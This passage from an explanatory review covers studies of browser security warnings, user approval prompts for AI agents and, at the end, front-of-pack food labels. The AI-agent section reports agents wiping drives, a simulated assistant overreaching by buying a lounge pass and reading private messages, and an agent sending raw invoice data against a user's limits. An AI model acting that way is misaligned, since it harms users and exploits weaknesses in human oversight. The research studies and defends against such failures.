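Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried to direct users' attention to the one field that should decide their choice, such as the name of a program's publisher. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), they had online workers dismiss the same message many times in quick succession, then changed its contents. According to Vance and colleagues, only 14 percent noticed the change at once. Some of the designs Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested only highlighted the field. Others made users wait or interact with the field before continuing, and these made users two to three times as likely to make an informed decision.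 In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), they varied how often people saw the message and found that frequent exposure cut to a third the share who noticed the change.

Both experiments took place in a single session, so they can't show whether forced attention lasts for days or weeks. The burden on users is easier to predict, because they face it every time, even when the message is harmless. If a design added three seconds to each warning, a person who saw as many as the students did would lose about an hour a year. By Herley's test, that is worthwhile only if the warnings prevent more than an hour's worth of harm. Changing a warning's colour adds no delay, although animations might. Vance and colleagues tracked whether people obeyed the warnings, but not how much the changes irritated them.

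How users must respond to a warning also matters. Typing a skill's name, as OpenClaw's install command sometimes requires, makes users look at the name, which could help them notice a skill that imitates a popular one. But it doesn't make them read the reason for the warning. If the reason were that the skill sends files to an unknown address, typing that address would be a better test of attention.

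In *Security Messages*, Eargle (2017) added human faces to warnings, on the theory that people instinctively respond to signs of threat in others. In an online experiment, 510 workers classified images, and a malware warning modelled on Google Chrome's sometimes interrupted them. They generally heeded the warning more often when it showed a frightened or disgusted face than when it showed a neutral face or none. In a brain-scanning study of 23 people, activity in the right amygdala, which is involved in responding to threats, depended on the face's expression.

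Eargle analysed at most the first four warnings that each person saw, because behaviour changed at around the fourth. The experiment therefore shows that faces can help when a warning is new, but gives little evidence about how well they would work after a month. A frightened face might lose its effect like any other image, and people could find it more annoying than a change of colour.

### Borrowed risk and artificial warning rates

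People in an experiment may reasonably assume that the researchers won't let them come to harm. Schechter and colleagues thought that being on a university campus, or signing a consent form that promised not to record private information, could have made their participants feel safe. Participants may also have felt obliged to finish the tasks to earn their $25, even though they could have stopped at any time and kept the money.

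Schechter and colleagues also tested whether people behave differently when the risk isn't their own. They gave some participants a test account and asked them to play a doctor banking online. After the warning page, 63 percent of these role players entered the password, compared with 36 percent of participants who used their own accounts. Across all three signs of danger, the role players behaved significantly less securely. Telling some of them that the doctor cared about security didn't help. Many security experiments use invented accounts, so they probably make people look more careless than they are.

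Other features of an experiment can make people look more careful. Participants may guess that the topic is security or behave better because they are being watched. The instructions can also prompt the caution that the warning is meant to prompt. In the phone experiment, the researchers listed the dangerous permissions in advance and said that students who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose course credit. The 87 percent who obeyed at the start were following an explicit rule that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

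Participants also see far more warnings than most people do. In the scanner, they saw 160 in about 15 minutes. The phone experiment used a more realistic number and found a similar pattern, which supports the laboratory findings on the direction of the effect but not on its speed. More than a third of the warnings in the phone experiment still listed a dangerous permission. If only one in 1,000 did, users would have much more practice at accepting, but they might also respond more strongly to a rare warning that looked different. Someone whose AI agent asks for approval dozens of times in an afternoon is closer to the laboratory conditions than someone who sees a browser warning twice a year.

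These problems make a laboratory click-through rate an unreliable estimate of everyday behaviour. In *Alice in Warningland*, which covers more than 25 million warnings in real browsers, users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are more reliable because the artificial setting affects both groups, though it can still exaggerate or hide a difference between them.

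Most of these experiments also count obeying the warning as success. In Egelman and colleagues' experiment, every site that triggered a warning was fake, so leaving was always the right choice. A warning that scared people away from every website, including real ones, would have scored as well as Firefox's warning did.

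## Browser usage records: certificate warnings and site-identity marks

Browser makers can record what people do when they see a real warning, whereas laboratory studies have to invent a task and a threat. Certificate warnings are the hardest browser warnings for users to judge, even when they read them.

A website certificate is a file that links a web address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address. The browser checks the certificate before loading the page. Someone who intercepts the connection, such as the operator of a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, normally can't present a valid certificate for the real site, so the browser shows a warning. But the browser usually can't distinguish an attack from a harmless error, so it shows the same warning when an administrator misconfigures the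 server or forgets to renew a certificate, or when a hotel's Wi-Fi redirects guests to its login page.

Malware and phishing warnings are much more reliable. In the studies below, they came from Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites. The list contained so few mistakes that users should almost always have left when warned.

### Click-through rates in 2013

In *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed 25.4 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013. The records came from people who shared usage statistics with Google or Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

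| Warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of every type except Chrome's certificate warning. In *Crying Wolf* and a later replication, participants clicked through 55 to 80 percent of the certificate warnings in slightly older versions of Firefox. Mozilla had since changed the wording, but Akhawe and Felt attributed part of the difference between these results and the browser usage records to the laboratory setting. In the replication, more than 40 percent of participants said the setting influenced them to continue.

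The Firefox certificate figure is the weakest in the table. It comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing pre-release versions, while the Chrome figure comes from 16.7 million. The original Firefox measurement gave a click-through rate of 4.3 percent, but it included warnings inside frames (sections of a page that load content from elsewhere), where users may never notice them. Only the newest versions of Firefox could count full-page warnings separately, which is why the sample is small.

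Some users who clicked through were paying attention. Firefox offered to remember their decision permanently, and in 21 percent of cases they unticked that option. Chrome users continued past 82 percent of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57 percent of warnings about an expired certificate, and they clicked through the untrusted-issuer warnings faster. Untrusted-issuer warnings were the most common type, so habituation could explain both results. Another possible reason is that a certificate from an untrusted issuer triggers a warning on every visit, while an expired one surprises people on a site that used to work.

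Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Linux users clicked through 35 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent for Windows users. Linux attracts less malware, but that doesn't protect its users from phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks, although they inferred skill from people's choice of software rather than measuring it.

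### Why Chrome users clicked through more often

Warnings that took more clicks to bypass didn't always have lower click-through rates. Bypassing the certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, which could explain the 37-point gap. But the malware and phishing warnings took one click to bypass in Firefox and two in Chrome, and Chrome's click-through rates were still higher.

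Firefox users may have been more cautious than Chrome users. Akhawe and Felt thought this could explain only a few percentage points of the gap, because the same difference between users should have affected malware and phishing warnings, where the gaps were much smaller. That argument depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. Chrome's click-through rate was about twice Firefox's for both phishing and certificate warnings, so a difference between the users could matter more than they supposed.

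Stored exceptions also distort the comparison. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times, clicking through whenever a warning appears. In Firefox they see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50 percent. In Chrome they see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90 percent, although they made the same choices.

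Chrome also refused to let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Warnings that users could not bypass made up 20 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1 percent of Firefox's, and the click-through rates don't include them. If users would have heeded all of these warnings, leaving them out could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

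In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) showed Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning to isolate the effect of design. (SSL is an older name for the technology that encrypts web connections.) The researchers randomly assigned users to the standard Chrome warning or one of six experimental designs, and recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days in August 2013.

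| Warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Standard Chrome warning | 67.9% |
| Standard, with a drawing of a policeman | 68.9% |
| Standard, with a drawing of a criminal | 66.5% |
| Standard, with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Copy without its human figure | 55.9% |
| Copy in Google's visual style | 55.8% |

The copy of Firefox's warning lowered the click-through rate by 12 points, about a third of the 37-point gap between the browsers. It lacked Firefox's final confirmation box, where 15 percent of Firefox users turned back. Felt and colleagues estimated that adding the box would have lowered the rate by another 8 points (15 percent of the copy's 56.1 percent rate), so the warning's design explained between 12 and 20 points of the gap. The rest must have come from other differences between the browsers or their users.

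Drawings of faces had little effect on whether Chrome users clicked through warnings. A criminal staring at the user lowered click-through by 1.4 points, and a policeman didn't lower it at all. Eargle's laboratory participants had heeded warnings more often when they saw a frightened or disgusted face, but those faces were different from the Chrome drawings, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

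An extra click also seemed to make little difference, since 98 percent of users who took the first step past the copied warning went on to take the second. However, that figure leaves out anyone who stopped before the first step because they couldn't see how to continue.

### Adherence without comprehension

Google's next redesign, described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015), aimed to help users understand the threat or, if that failed, at least to persuade them not to continue. It replaced technical language about certificates and credentials with the heading "Your connection is not private" and a sentence saying attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. A standard readability formula put the old text at an eleventh-grade level and the new text between sixth and seventh grade.

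The simpler text barely improved comprehension. One survey question asked what might happen if people ignored the warning while checking email. The choices were that a hacker might read the email, which was correct, or that the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49 percent answered correctly, up from 38 percent with the old text, but guessing would have produced 50 percent. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the user ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either version, only 18 percent chose bank statements. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

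The new warning's visual design changed behaviour much more than its text did. The warning had a bright blue button for leaving the site and hid the link for continuing behind a grey button marked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design" because it shows users which choice the browser maker recommends, even if they don't read the text. In a randomised trial on pre-release versions of Chrome, adherence was 30.9 percent with the old warning, 32.1 percent when only the text changed, and 58.3 percent with both the new text and the new design.

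When Google released the redesign to everyone in August 2014, adherence rose from 37 to 62 percent. It was still 61 percent several months later, so novelty was probably not the main cause. At those rates, users who shared statistics clicked through about 5 million fewer warnings in the first four weeks than they would have with the old design.

The trial changed several visual features at once, so it can't separate the effect of the blue button from that of the hidden link. Some users may have left only because they didn't realise they could continue. Felt and colleagues checked Chrome's help centre and found no complaints from people who couldn't find the link, but frustrated users may be more likely to open another browser than to complain.

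Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) describes a Firefox redesign with the same two goals. Mozilla considered adherence especially important when users didn't fully understand the situation. It also wanted to keep people who saw these errors from switching to another browser. A browser maker therefore has both commercial and safety reasons not to make a warning too hard to bypass.

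### Familiar sites and users' own reasons

What users already believe about a site affects whether they heed even an accurate warning. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014), in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, analysed 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings and checked whether each site was in the user's browsing history. Users clicked through 25.4 percent of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1 percent of those about new sites.

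Almuhimedi and colleagues asked online workers how they would respond to a malware warning after following a link. In the basic version of the survey, 37 percent said they would continue to YouTube, but only 3 percent would continue to an unfamiliar blog. Many reasoned that YouTube was well known and had never given them malware, so the warning was probably wrong. A site's reputation is a sensible way to judge its owner, but attackers can plant malware on a reputable site without the owner's knowledge. A popular agent skill would pose the same problem if an attacker took over its author's account.

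Familiarity with a site doesn't fully explain how often users clicked through warnings. The daily click-through rate for previously visited sites ranged from 16 to 54 percent, and the overall rate wasn't higher on days when more of the blocked sites were familiar. In February 2013, attackers compromised an advertising network, which triggered malware warnings on ABC News and YouTube. The click-through rate fell from 15 to 8 percent, although the familiarity of these sites would suggest a rise. News outlets had reported the problem and told readers to heed the warnings, which may have given users a reason to believe them.

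More detail from the browser didn't help in the same way. In an interactive version of the survey, 16 percent of participants opened Google's safety guide or a technical report on the site before deciding whether to continue to YouTube. They continued at the same rate as everyone else. Participants complained that the guide was too general or too long, and some said they would search for news about the site instead.

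Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, questioned more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users when they encountered real warnings. People had many reasons for continuing or leaving, which varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. Reeder and colleagues concluded that designers would have to correct many smaller misunderstandings specific to particular contexts.

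This is better evidence than a survey about hypothetical decisions, because people were explaining a decision they had just faced. But it can still underestimate habituation. The brain-scanning experiments suggest that people stop examining familiar warnings without realising it, in which case they can't report that as their reason.

### What a low click-through rate can hide

A low click-through rate is good evidence that warnings protect users when nearly every warning is correct, as with Safe Browsing. It is much weaker evidence for certificate warnings, because it doesn't show whether users heeded the correct ones.

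Suppose two browsers each show 1,000 certificate warnings, of which 100 are about real attacks. Users of the first browser click through 20 percent of warnings regardless of the cause, including 20 of the warnings about real attacks. Users of the second can usually recognise a false alarm, and they click through 395 of the 900 false alarms and 5 of the 100 warnings about real attacks. Their click-through rate is 40 percent, twice that of the first group, but they continue into a quarter as many attacks.

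Chrome's 2014 redesign could have produced either kind of improvement. Felt and colleagues didn't know which warnings were about real attacks, so they couldn't tell whether adherence had risen for those warnings. Approval rates for coding agents have the same limitation.

Akhawe and Felt wanted a click-through rate of zero even for false alarms, and expected browser makers to reduce the number of those alarms. One argument for this position is that a website that loses visitors has a reason to fix its certificate. This is a real benefit, but it requires keeping users from harmless sites, and it doesn't mean that those users judged the risk well.

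How a browser stores exceptions can also change the click-through rate without changing anyone's judgment. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) describes four policies among eight major browsers. A browser that quickly forgets an exception repeats false alarms, while one that keeps it forever can leave the user exposed indefinitely after a single mistake. A field experiment with six policies found substantial differences between them. Comparisons of click-through rates therefore need to count repeat visits as well as warnings.

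### Company names in the address bar

Browsers have also used passive marks to reassure people. An extended-validation certificate costs more than an ordinary one because the certificate authority also verifies the legal identity of the company behind the site. In early 2019, Chrome still displayed the company's name and country next to the web address, so a PayPal customer would see "PayPal, Inc. [US]". A fake PayPal site wasn't supposed to get the same certificate, so in theory a careful customer would notice the name was missing.

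Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Web's Identity Crisis* by hiding the company names from a random 1 percent of Chrome users for two weeks and comparing them with another 1 percent who still saw the names. Each group contained millions of browsers. If people relied on the names, those who no longer saw them should have hesitated to enter information.

| Behaviour on sites with extended validation | Name shown | Name hidden |
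|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per 100 page visits | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Saved-card suggestions accepted | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| Page visits on which the user opened the site-information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Users opened the panel by clicking the mark, and few did anything once it was open, so many of the extra clicks may have been accidents or idle curiosity. Thompson and colleagues also examined 20 popular sites separately, and people visited one of them slightly less often when the name was missing.

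The names disappeared from genuine sites with correct addresses, so the experiment simulated an attack that was perfect except for the missing name. It doesn't show whether a name would help someone who was already suspicious. But it is much stronger evidence than the earlier laboratory studies, which had only a few dozen participants, because people were using their own accounts and money.

The names also did not reliably identify a company. One researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the well-known payments company and obtained a certificate in that name. Even an attentive user could have mistaken one for the other. Thompson and colleagues found that people felt no less comfortable logging in when the login page showed the wrong country next to the company name. Later in 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved company names out of the address bar and into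 the site-information panel.

Thompson and colleagues recommended interruptive warnings about suspicious sites instead of passive marks on good ones. In their presentation, they compared the warnings to a car's "check engine" light and the marks to an imaginary "engine OK" light. A driver would see the "engine OK" light on almost every journey and would have to notice when it went out. With interruptive warnings, the browser interrupts users only when it detects a problem, but it gives no warning about a new phishing site that isn't yet on any list.

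### The padlock and current practice

Browsers kept the padlock longer than company names, but people often misunderstood it. It showed that the connection was encrypted, but it did not show whether the site's operator was honest. Carroll reports in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* that only 5 percent of UK adults understood it.

In *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022), researchers at Google surveyed 1,880 US Chrome users. Only 11 percent thought the padlock meant a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59 percent included connection security among several meanings, and 30 percent left it out. About half of all respondents thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site.

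Participants in the survey also saw an unfamiliar online plant shop with a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon. With the padlock, 74 percent said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53 percent with the settings icon and 50 percent with no icon. Among people who mentioned the padlock when explaining their judgment, 88 percent of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 percent of those who understood it. Misplaced trust would produce this pattern, although the shop in the survey was legitimate.

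These effects are much larger than those Thompson and colleagues found in real browsing. The two studies tested different marks, and the survey also told people to assess the shop's trustworthiness, which gave them a reason to look for clues. In Schechter and colleagues' experiment, where people were busy with banking tasks, the missing padlock didn't make anyone stop. The survey is good evidence of what people think the padlock means, but it probably overstates how often they use it.

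The padlock had lost most of its value as a sign that a site was genuine. When Herley wrote in 2009, phishing sites rarely had certificates. By early 2021, according to an industry report that von Zezschwitz and colleagues quote, 83 percent of phishing attacks used them. If 95 percent of honest sites also had certificates, then seeing a padlock on a site with a 10 percent chance of being fake would lower that chance only to about 9 percent. In 2019, the FBI told the public not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon.

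Google announced in 2018 that it would gradually remove Chrome's marks for secure pages and treat security as the default. In 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a settings icon, which still opens the panel with connection details but no longer seems to indicate that a site is safe. People could still take the absence of a warning as reassurance, but only 6 percent of participants in the plant-shop survey mentioned this.

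Browsers have also become stricter about sites that don't encrypt connections. In 2020, Firefox introduced an optional mode that tries to use encryption everywhere and warns the user when a site doesn't support it. Chrome and Edge followed in 2021. In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome would turn on its version by default in October 2026 and ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without encryption.

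The click-through rates from 2013 therefore describe warnings that browsers no longer show, from a time when encryption was much less common. They are a poor guide to how people will respond to Chrome's new question. Most sites now support encryption, so users should rarely see the question, and the habituation experiments suggest that they will be more likely to keep paying attention to it as a result.

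## Approval prompts in AI agents: usage records and controlled tests

A browser warns users when it detects a problem. AI agents ask for approval much more often, including for harmless actions, and usually leave the user to judge the risk. An approval prompt also covers one action in the middle of a task, whereas a directory's verdict covers a whole skill and appears before installation.

### What a prompt shows

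Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. One was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked for approval before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Wang and colleagues write that a single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, could trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command and call to an outside service.

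A command is a line of code that tells the computer what to do, and it can be hard to tell from the code what will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for the result. The user could also tell Codex to stop asking for permission to run the editing command, which can change other files too.

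### Approval rates and standing permissions

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39 percent of plans, in which the agent describes how it proposes to do a task.

The 97 percent figure, like a browser's click-through rate, doesn't show whether users refused the right requests. Anthropic suspects many users approve prompts by reflex, but also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Even an attentive user would approve nearly all of those.

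Users reject some plans, so they don't agree to everything automatically. But they might not reject more commands even if they gave them the same attention, because they have more reasons to reject a plan. A safe plan can still be the wrong way to do the job, and users see it before the agent has done the work, when changing course is easy.

Many users avoid prompts by giving permission in advance. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any command, and that another 43 percent had rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. At some point, 62 percent of users had either turned off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

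Rules remove prompts that users would have approved, and users who tend to approve everything are probably the most likely to turn prompts off. Both effects lower the approval rate among the remaining prompts, so 97 percent may understate how readily users as a whole let agents act.

Users who give up approval prompts may still oversee the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have moved their attention from individual requests to the progress of the work. Watching progress can catch an agent heading in the wrong direction, but the user may notice too late to stop one command that deletes a database.

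### A planted dangerous command

Researchers have to know which request is dangerous to find out whether people notice it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on a coding task in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

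Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The decline fits the habituation experiments, but other explanations are possible. Fifty harmless requests are also evidence that the agent is reliable, so it may have been reasonable for testers to relax, even though that evidence was little help in judging a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the planted prompt's position. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest from the start.

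With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger problem, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. In Schechter and colleagues' study, role players took more risks with an invented bank account than other participants took with their own. Someone hired to test software may also assume that the environment is disposable. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether the same people would miss most such commands or some people are consistently careful.

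Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most prompts with its automated reviewer. Its announcement doesn't include how often testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether the 13.6 percent recognised the danger or were just more likely to refuse any command.

The exact rate therefore probably doesn't apply to developers working on their own projects. But even if they refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 6 in 10. The study is much better evidence of inattention than the 97 percent approval rate, because the testers were always wrong to approve.

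### What makes people look harder

People who use these agents at work say they check some requests more carefully than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 77 percent said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete something or to gain more privileges, and 64 percent did so when a request was unexpected. Some were also more careful at work than on personal projects.

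A third of respondents said they had become less careful about prompts over time. Interviewees also linked reduced care to deadlines, the number of requests, and sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach. One complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

It can be sensible to check commands less carefully in a sandbox, because the possible damage is smaller, but a deadline doesn't make a command any safer. A company's records wouldn't show whether a user approved a command because of the sandbox or the deadline, since they show only the approval.

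Forty-eight percent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. These answers are self-reported, and people who have stopped noticing familiar prompts may not realise it. The practitioners' account can still be compatible with the tester study. If users rely on a first impression to decide how closely to read a prompt, they won't look closely at a dangerous command that resembles the previous fifty.

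Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review an agent's actions closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 70 percent among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43 percent among those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless.

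Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code less often approved four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secret files, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

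### Commands and their consequences

A user who reads an approval prompt in full may still not know what will happen. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of these, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effects on files. (Some cases involved both.) For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt more closely wouldn't help, because the dangerous code is in the script file.

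The reports show that uninformative prompts can contribute to harm outside the laboratory, but they can't show how often prompts fail. People rarely publish an account of a disaster that a prompt prevented, and Zhong and colleagues don't know how many harmless actions users approved.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information improves decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so a prompt that shows only the next step gives the user no reason to refuse.

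The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of prompt, 20 people to each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
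| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence statement showed the user that the attachment came from raw invoice data and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It didn't indicate whether this broke the user's rules, so the user still had to judge that.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of moving from the log to the consequence statement is less certain. After statistical adjustment, this step lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, participants approved the same number of unsafe requests with either design, 7 of 30.

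Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants a good reason to stay alert. In real use, disruption to legitimate work would matter more. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and people respond as they did in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the consequence statement would stop about 3 more unsafe actions, but users would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. Each decision would take about 17 seconds longer, adding about 14 minutes for every 50 prompts. By Herley's test, the change is worthwhile for payments and deletions but not for minor edits.

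Zhong and colleagues propose asking for approval after the agent has acted. Their experimental file system holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, and the user reviews the results before making them permanent. The user can then judge what happened to the files without predicting it from a command. Some actions, such as reading a password, can't be undone, so the system still requires approval before the agent can access sensitive files.

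Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action. Their interviewees already considered this when deciding how careful to be, but had to work it out for themselves.

### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide some questions before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. It attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for. For example, it tried to buy a lounge pass and read private messages.

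One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Permission design | Average prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the user was asked |
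|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Review by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. The main reason was that participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, users had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

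People who wrote rules saw about 40 percent fewer prompts than the case-by-case group but approved a larger share of the overreach they saw, which complicates the view that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. Part of the difference arose because "never" rules had already blocked some actions that users would have refused. But that can't explain all of it, because 60 percent of overreach actions in the group with rules ran, compared with 40 percent in the case-by-case group, counting those that never triggered a prompt.

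Writing rules may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, much as a safety label can lead users to check less carefully themselves. Yan's experiment can't confirm this, because the designs differed in several ways. Participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

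Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and most people in every group allowed it. They may have welcomed the unrequested help. But some approvals contradicted participants' earlier answers. Of the overreach actions referred to participants under "ask" rules, 56 matched examples to which they had answered "never" before the simulated day. They approved 24 of those 56.

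The experiment is a weaker test of habituation. The whole study took participants about 11 minutes, and even the case-by-case group saw only 18 prompts, far fewer than a developer may see in a day. Cutting prompts could still help people who have been clicking through them for hours. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, although the results were similar among participants recruited earlier.

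Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions without stopping any necessary work, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Those participants didn't know this when they wrote the rule, and it was reasonable to leave the decision for later. An interface could help by showing which kinds of action each rule would allow, block or ask the user about.

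### Reusing consent

If users won't write firm rules in advance, a system could learn from the decisions they make while using it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data they would let an assistant share in imagined situations, and built a model that predicted their choices with 85.1 percent accuracy. Such predictions are useful only if the choices were sound, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than preference. In Anthropic's study, 86 percent of the testers approved the planted commands, so a system trained on those decisions would learn to approve them too.

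*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited approach, in which the user chooses how far each approval extends. Most "always allow" buttons apply to a whole tool, so someone who lets an agent search a sales folder may also let it search their private files. Its system, ConLeash, offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only within the sales folder. The agent can then take similar actions without asking, but a search elsewhere triggers a new prompt.

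Sixteen people tried both designs on tasks involving files, commands and messages. They chose "always allow" in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash, and in 13.3 percent when that option covered the whole tool. With ConLeash, earlier approvals covered 41.9 percent of the agent's actions, so those actions needed no new prompt. Before the study, only 3 of the 16 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away.

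The experiment shows that people will use narrower permissions if the interface offers them, at least in a short session with a small group. It doesn't show that they make better decisions when the agent tries to exceed those permissions. ConLeash then prompts the user again, but a user who approves the new request without reading it is no safer than before.

Narrow permissions may also leave many prompts in place. Li and colleagues examined 50 real sessions from six developers and judged that 291 of the agents' 1,435 actions, about one in five, went beyond what the user had authorised. A permission for the whole tool would have let all 291 through without a prompt. ConLeash detected 278 of them, and each one it referred to the user would have required another decision.

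## Food, energy and hygiene labels in real purchases

Food, appliances and restaurants had simplified labels long before AI products did, and researchers can use sales records to check what effect those labels have. For restaurants, they can also use hospital records, which come closer to measuring harm.

### Nutrition labels in French supermarkets

In 2016, the French government was choosing between four nutrition labels for the front of food packages. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues tested all four in real shops in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (2020). They randomly chose ten supermarkets for each label and another 20 as a control group. Research assistants put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in four categories: bread, pastries, canned meals and fresh prepared foods such as pizza.

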